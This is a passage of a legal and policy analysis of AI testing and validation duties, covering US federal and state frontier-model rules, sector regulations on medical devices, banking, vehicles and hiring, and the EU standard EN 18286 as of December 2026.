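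The June order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

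The order uses the benchmark only to bring high-scoring models into the framework, and sets no score at which a model is safe to release. The benchmark also measures only one kind of danger. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, in the sense of aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns of gaps if large developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review period is too short to find the risks.

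Ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce used a much stronger power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

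The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code, and in 2016 the Bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the regulations exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case against the letter. In July the head of the Bureau told a House committee that the controls had not gone through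 interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together the steps amount to licensing in practice. Conner sets out the argument more fully for the Center for American Progress. The main evidence is that, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration had reportedly approved. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that the government wanted to stop.

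Others read the June order as doing much less. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) infers that the administration wanted to examine advanced models without having to approve them, based on the ban on licensing and a review period cut to 30 days from 90 in an earlier outline. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Conner's, that the order creates a useful structure but doesn't require anyone to take part.

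The second reading is right that the order creates no duty to submit a model. But Conner's argument is about how the government has behaved, and section 3(c) doesn't rebut it, because that provision limits only what its own section of the order authorises. Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Even if a court eventually finds that requirement unlawful, a company whose main product is offline for months may not be able to wait for the judgment. Developers therefore have good reason not to treat a government request as purely voluntary. Still, two episodes in one summer are weak evidence of a settled system, and a future administration could drop the practice without changing any law.

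The framework for frontier models would in any case be an unusual form of licensing. An aircraft manufacturer applying for certification can read the requirements and plan its tests around them, but this framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Conner's open questions in October included basic ones, such as which models it covers.

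### The September accord

In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

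In December the companies added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by the end of the month each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, who need criteria to audit against. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could produce better evidence than the 2023 order did if the companies publish both the standards and the findings, but it doesn't oblige them to produce any evidence by a particular date.

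### California and New York

The firmest US duties on frontier developers now come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which a working group convened at the governor's request set out principles for legislators. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.

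A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the developer uses outside evaluators and how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

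SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum level of risk, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A promise to run a particular test therefore becomes enforceable once the developer puts it in the framework. This goes well beyond the 2023 order, which let companies report results without holding them to their plans. The penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because committing to stop a release at a stated score carries more legal risk than committing to "consider" the score. The AI Act at least requires a provider's thresholds to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, whereas California mostly relies on developers publishing their frameworks and readers recognising weak ones.

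New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a duty of result, and developers would have needed strong evidence to show they had met it. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

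The federal government has tried to displace state laws like these but has not yet succeeded. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the administration's policies. Neither document suspends SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so developers should plan to comply with both laws.

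Federal pre-emption of state laws would not necessarily end developers' duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law first and then pre-empt the states. Under that plan, developers would have to submit much the same reports to one government instead of several.

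### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further, but none is law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would mandate evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at rules for frontier models and for the government's power to restrict them. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

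### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main content | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, section 4.2 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers report training, security of weights and red-team results | Report |
| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | Never final | Quarterly reports and answers to questions | Report, if adopted |
| M-24-10 | Replaced April 2025 | Agencies test AI that affects safety or rights | Run tests |
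| M-25-21 | In force | Agencies test high-impact AI and assess its effects before use | Run tests and document; binds vendors only by contract |
| June 2026 order | In force; framework unpublished | Developers may offer access before release | None; participation is voluntary |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Lifted | Licence needed before foreign access | Obtain permission |
| September 2026 accord | Signed by six companies | Internal controls, auditors and board review | Promise |
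| SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish assessment results; report incidents | Document, report and keep one's own rules |
| RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours | Document, report and keep one's own rules |

The two memoranda are the only instruments here that clearly require testing, and the only ones that classify AI by its use. The others classify a model by how its developer made it or by what it can do. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, laws most commonly define a frontier model by the computing power used in training. The 2023 order had two complementary definitions, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes, and neither depended on a particular use.

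A frontier model and a high-risk use are therefore different categories, although one product can fall into both. Essay-marking software is high-risk under the AI Act even if its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 applies to a frontier model even when its use is not high-risk, such as helping a novelist with dialogue.

Suppose the essay-marking company builds its product on a frontier model. The model's developer may have thoroughly tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons and published the results in California. Those results are useful to the public, but they don't show whether the software marks second-language candidates fairly, because the developer never tested for that. The company has to run that test itself, though none of the frontier-model rules in the table requires it to.

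## Testing and validation duties under US sector and state law

The most explicit validation duties in US law apply to specific products or decisions, such as a heart monitor, a home valuation or a hiring test. Several are decades old. These duties apply to AI because manufacturers, banks and employers now use it for work the rules already covered. Their legal force varies considerably, and two of the best known lost much of it in 2026.

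### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires both verification and validation by name. Its 1996 quality rules for device makers had a separate provision on each. The new version of those rules, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Federal law now requires American device makers to follow this standard, which is voluntary in many other settings.

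Clause 7.3 of the standard uses "verification" and "validation" in the engineering sense. The manufacturer must write plans for both that include methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques and a rationale for the sample size. It must validate on units that represent the finished product and complete validation before releasing the product to customers. The AI Act also requires thresholds but does not mention sample size.

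The manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might specify that the software must catch 90% of the strokes in a set of scans that specialists have already read. Testing against that figure is verification. To validate the software, the manufacturer must also check whether 90% is good enough for an emergency department, whether the figure holds on hospitals' own scanners, and whether a tired doctor on a night shift will understand the alert.

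These duties cover all medium- and high-risk devices, and low-risk ones that run on software. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page says the design and development requirements also apply to devices in clinical investigation. If a manufacturer skips validation, the device is legally "adulterated" and illegal to sell, even if it has harmed no one.

FDA staff can check the evidence before and after sale. Reviewers see test results in the manufacturer's application. For most AI devices, the manufacturer argues in that application that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Inspectors may later visit the company and read its design records. According to the law firm King & Spalding, design and development is one of six areas in the new inspection process, and investigators now choose what to examine based on the company's risks. A company whose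 main risk lies in a machine-learning model can expect investigators to ask how it validated that model.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, report subgroup results with confidence intervals, and check that users can work with the device. It also warns developers that "validation" has two senses. Such guidance isn't binding, even in final form. A manufacturer may propose another method, but it will have to persuade reviewers who are used to the recommended one. The FDA can also authorise some changes to a model in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

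An explicit duty to validate doesn't guarantee strong evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected, and those for 93 reported no multi-site evaluation. The summaries leave out much of what FDA reviewers see, and the study predates the draft guidance. Still, a retrospective test at one hospital is weak evidence of how a device will perform at another.

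Some medical software falls outside the testing and validation duties for medical devices. A program that supports a doctor's decision may not count as a device if it doesn't analyse images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### Banks and lenders

From 2011 until April 2026, the fullest official American account of model validation was a guidance letter to banks, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defined "model" broadly enough to cover both a simple loss forecast and a neural network. Validation had three elements:

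- evaluating whether the model's theory, data and assumptions were sound;
- monitoring it in use, including whether staff had implemented it correctly and whether it still suited current conditions;
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened, for instance by checking forecast loan defaults against real ones.

SR 11-7 also called for validators who, generally, had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They needed enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed. Banks were to validate purchased models as well as their own, so a company selling credit-scoring software could expect its customers to ask for test results, even though it had no direct duty to the Federal Reserve.

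Because SR 11-7 was only guidance, a bank that departed from it did not in itself break the law. But examiners compared banks' practices with it and could tell a bank to fix any shortcomings they found, so banks had good reason to treat it as nearly binding.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

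The new guidance has much less force. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, announced that the guidance sets no "enforceable standards" and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if they link its poor risk management to unsafe practices or to a breach of another law. A large bank would therefore be unwise to disband its validation team, but an examiner can no longer object simply because the bank doesn't have one.

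The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. The agencies had some reason to exclude these models, since a written recommendation is harder to compare with an outcome than a forecast is. But the exclusion leaves banks without this guidance on the models they understand least. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on such models.

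Lenders still have some binding duties. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit scoring system only if that system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The system's developers must have validated it by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must have it revalidated periodically. A lender that leaves age out of its scoring doesn't have to meet these requirements.

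Congress was more direct about software that estimates home values for mortgages, requiring lenders that use it to have quality controls that include random sample testing. The agencies' rule on these controls, which took effect in October 2025, lets lenders set the sample size and the acceptable error.

### Vehicles

Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. The agency buys and tests some vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. A manufacturer may not certify a vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false. The statute doesn't prescribe how to check compliance, but in practice the manufacturer needs test results or engineering analysis that it can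 produce if the agency asks.

The larger difficulty for AI is that the standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives. A company can therefore truthfully certify a robotaxi under those standards without showing that it yields to pedestrians.

Incident reporting fills part of this gap. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency eased the order in June 2025, and reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days. The reports are useful evidence about systems on the road, but they become available only after a crash. They also omit how far each company's vehicles have driven, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate a crash rate.

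State law can be stricter than federal law for carmakers. California has required a company to obtain a permit before deploying driverless cars, and to certify that it has tested and validated the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. This is closer to the FDA's approach than any federal requirement for carmakers.

### Hiring tests and the Uniform Guidelines

Validation has its own history in hiring. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that an employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. Congress wrote this form of liability, known as disparate-impact liability, into Title VII in 1991.

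Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to help employers comply with federal law against employment discrimination. The Guidelines cover any procedure used to select people, including software that scores CVs. The employer is responsible for compliance, but the software supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed in 2024 on the theory that a software supplier had acted as the employers' agent.

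An employer begins by calculating the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a screening tool selects 60 of 200 men and 22 of 100 women:

- men's selection rate: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- women's selection rate: 22 ÷ 100 = 22%
- impact ratio for women: 22% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is only a rule of thumb. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. Few people would want a finding of discrimination to depend on two applicants, so the Guidelines also take statistical significance and small sample sizes into account.

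A ratio of 0.73 doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers. The Guidelines ask that question next. They treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they recognise three kinds of validity. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the definitions:

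- Criterion-related validity rests on data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. An employer might compare applicants' scores with their supervisors' ratings a year later.
- Content validity rests on data showing that the test represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity rests on data showing that the test measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail, that matters for success in the job.

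A tool that ranks CVs by patterns in past data will usually need a criterion-related validity study, because a CV is not a sample of the applicant's work. Such a study is difficult because the employer can rate the job performance of only the people it hired. They mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to make the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it is. The Guidelines require the employer to document any statistical adjustment for this.

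### The Guidelines after the EEOC's vote

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the EEOC approved a final rule. The government had projected in its regulatory agenda that the rule would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines (National Law Review, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management had already dropped them from the federal government's own hiring rules on 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures (NT Lakis, 2026).

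The legal argument for rescission comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June. It concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they threaten employers with liability for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to make decisions based on race. The Office also objects to the paperwork, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. In the Office's view, employment practices are presumptively job-related, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

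The opinion's concern about the burden on employers is reasonable, since Title VII does not require a study in the Guidelines' format and a small employer could hardly produce one without hiring a specialist. But the opinion's standard for employers is hard to reconcile with the statute. When a practice has a disparate impact, Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour relieves the employer of much of that burden. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders have also criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

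Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and neither the opinion nor the EEOC's vote repeals the statute. The EEOC is the federal agency most likely to ask for a validity study, but it has lost interest in doing so, and in September 2025 it had already told staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, so Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. An employer that is sued will want evidence that its tool predicts job performance, and a sound validity study remains a good way to provide it, even if the study omits some of the 34 items.

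### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a much narrower test. Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

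The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require the auditor to look at age or disability.

It sets no pass mark either. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the figure as evidence. The legally required audit also doesn't test whether the tool works, so it falls well short of validation. Software that chose applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.0 in a large enough sample, despite being useless for hiring.

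Few employers seem to have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some will not have used such tools, and the law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance".

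The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential instances, though they did not establish a violation in each case. The difference suggests that the low number of known violations is due more to the department's checks than to employers' conduct.

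### Colorado, Texas and California

Colorado nearly had a general duty like the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act never took effect. Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law concentrates on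 transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). None of these is a duty to test. A company may well need test results to describe its system's limitations accurately, but the 2024 Act would have given it a stronger reason to test.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The Act doesn't require private companies to test their systems for accuracy or bias, but the attorney general, who enforces it, can demand a description of a system's purpose, its known limitations and the metrics its developer uses to evaluate it. The Act also offers a defence to companies that find their own violations, including through adversarial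 testing or internal review.

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions, separate from SB 53's duties on frontier developers. One set, employment regulations in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and requires employers to keep the related data for four years. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but whether an employer tested is relevant in any discrimination case, as are the quality of the testing, how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did about it. An employer that tested once, found a problem and kept using the tool may therefore have a weaker defense.

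The other set comes from the state's privacy agency and covers businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out. An employer need not offer the opt-out for hiring decisions if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception safely, the employer needs something close to validation evidence.

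### Binding rules, guidance and defences

A developer should separate rules that order a test from those that merely reward one. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Who is responsible | Legal force | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA quality rules | Device manufacturer | Binding | Plans and results for design verification and validation | FDA reviewers and inspectors |
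| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Device manufacturer | Guidance | Independent, representative test data; subgroup results | FDA reviewers |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Bank | Guidance; departing from it is not itself grounds for criticism | Model reviews in proportion to risk | Bank examiners |
| Regulation B | Lender that uses age in credit scoring | Binding condition | Statistical validation, repeated periodically | Federal regulators and courts |
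| Home-valuation rule | Mortgage lender | Binding | Random sample testing | Federal regulators |
| Vehicle safety standards | Vehicle manufacturer | Binding | Grounds for certifying with reasonable care | Federal safety agency, after sale |
| Title VII | Employer | Binding; EEOC has voted to rescind its Guidelines | Proof of job-relatedness if there is a disparate impact | Mainly courts |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | Binding | Yearly independent bias audit | City consumer department |
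| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Binding from January 2027, unless delayed | Notices, records and human review | Attorney general |
| Texas AI Act | Developers and deployers | Binding ban on intentional discrimination; testing supports a defence | Metrics and known limitations, on demand | Attorney general |
| California employment rules | Employer | Binding; testing counts as evidence | Bias tests and four years of data | State civil rights department and courts |
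| California privacy rules | Business using the tool | Binding; decision rules from January 2027 | Notices; proof that a hiring tool works if there is no opt-out | State privacy agency |

State law can make following a framework such as NIST's a legal defence, and a state can later remove that defence. Colorado's 2024 Act would have given a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework, but its replacement does not, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

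Essay-marking software is high-risk under EU law but falls outside most of these US regimes, because it isn't a medical device, a bank model or a hiring tool, and California's privacy rules don't apply to public schools. A school district that wants proof that the software marks second-language pupils fairly will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

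## What compliance with a technical standard proves

Buyers and regulators often ask whether a product follows a technical standard, because that is easier to check than the product itself. As of December 2026, EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the only standard with legal effect under the AI Act. If a provider follows it, authorities will presume that the provider's procedures for building and testing AI are adequate, but not that a particular system is accurate, robust or fair.

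### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission begins by sending a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it sent one in May 2023, before the Act was final, to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In an amended request in June 2025, the Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15.

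JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The national bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment on the draft, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the final text.

The European Commission's own officials then assess the result using a checklist, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. A standard must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. In a trial review of all the AI drafts in February 2025, officials found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

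If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still formally object later that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant". That overstates the effect, because an authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence. Article 79 of the AI Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of a system's non-compliance. In practice, the presumption mainly means that a provider that followed the standard doesn't have to justify its approach from first principles, while an authority that disagrees has to explain why.

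### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission published the standard's reference on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

The presumption covers only the legal provisions listed in the standard's Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. CEN/CLC JTC 21's October 2025 draft listed Article 17(1) on quality management, the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The final version reportedly omits Article 72. A provider should check both the published annex and the decision before relying on the standard for anything beyond Article 17(1).

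The entry for Article 11(1) doesn't cover the whole paragraph. The first sentence of the paragraph requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. A separate rule requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies, and the presumption doesn't cover that rule.

The draft annex had two other limits. It covered the duty to have a risk management system only if that system itself complied with Article 9. It marked Article 17(2), on proportionality for small companies, as "not covered", so a start-up that follows a simplified version of the standard can't assume its simplifications are acceptable.

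Read literally, Article 40(1), as adopted in 2024, does not allow any standard to create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission evidently disagrees with that reading, since it requested a standard on quality management and published the reference. No court has settled the question, but it may never matter, because an authority would find it awkward to reject a standard that the Commission had endorsed.

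### What the draft requires of tests

Clause 8.4 of the October 2025 draft deals with verification and validation. The wording of the final standard may differ. Under the draft, a provider must:

- write test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse the provider has identified;
- set out the test conditions, so that the tests are reproducible;
- include acceptance limits, in the form of "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures";
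- complete validation before release, and again before releasing a modified version, even if the modification is not substantial;
- keep written evidence of the results, the conclusions and any action they call for.

For essay-marking software, the plan would identify the test essays, the examiners who marked them, the software version and the limit, such as 95% of marks within one point of an examiner's. Another team could use these details to repeat the test and compare its result.

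An earlier clause, on the source of the system's specifications, requires the provider to translate the law into explicit requirements for the system, covering accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight among other things. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. This is useful because it rules out phrases such as "marks essays fairly".

The draft is weaker on consultation. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under clause 8.4, providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An example beneath the clause calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing AI to recruit or manage workers. But an example doesn't create a requirement, so a provider could skip the consultation and still follow the standard.

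### Why a sound process does not prove a good system

Suppose two companies sell essay-marking software. One requires 95% of the software's marks to be within one point of an examiner's, and tests it on 4,000 essays from many kinds of school, including essays by second-language pupils. The other requires 70% and tests on 300 essays by native speakers. Both have dated plans, reproducible conditions, numerical thresholds and signed results, and both pass their own tests. An auditor who checks those documents against clause 8.4 could find them all in order, although only the first company has good evidence that its software is accurate enough for a national exam.

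The auditor could object that the second company translated the law badly, since the draft requires accuracy "according to the intended purpose". But to support this objection, the auditor needs some idea of what accuracy is appropriate for marking essays. EN 18286 covers companies in every sector, and the draft leaves accuracy testing to a separate standard, prEN 18229-2.

This limitation comes from the law that the standard supports. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should normally set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. But Article 17 regulates the company, so a standard that supports it has to set requirements for the company too. The draft includes a whole clause on staff competence.

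A good process still makes test results more credible, because the company set its limits in advance and can't quietly drop a test it failed. It also lets an authority repeat the test. But a company may follow every clause of the standard and find that its software gets a fifth of the marks badly wrong. Although the process worked well, the system should then stay off the market.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first building blocks. Its claim that the standard "changes everything" is too strong, because providers also need standards for the system itself, and those are still missing.

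### The standards still missing

The table shows the main standards that JTC 21 has planned for Articles 9 to 15, with EN 18286 for comparison.

| Subject | Standard | Provisions of the AI Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17(1); Article 11(1), first sentence | Reference published 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | No reference published |
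| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | No reference published |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10(2)(f) and (g), through the data standard | No reference published |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12 to 14 | No reference published |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 | No reference published |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | No reference published |

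The bias standard may never carry its own presumption of conformity. JTC 21 classed it as a supporting standard, which would be used through the data standard to help providers meet their duties to look for and correct bias. Other supporting standards cover methods for evaluating particular technologies, such as computer vision and natural language processing. The maker of essay-marking software would use the standard for natural language processing.

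In its first request, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged both organisations to act. Even with the Omnibus's later deadlines, a provider can't wait for the last standard before designing its tests, because data collection alone may take a year.

Even when finished, the standard on accuracy is more likely to help providers choose a metric and report it properly than to set a pass mark. Providers would still have to justify the figure they report.

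### What a provider can use in the meantime

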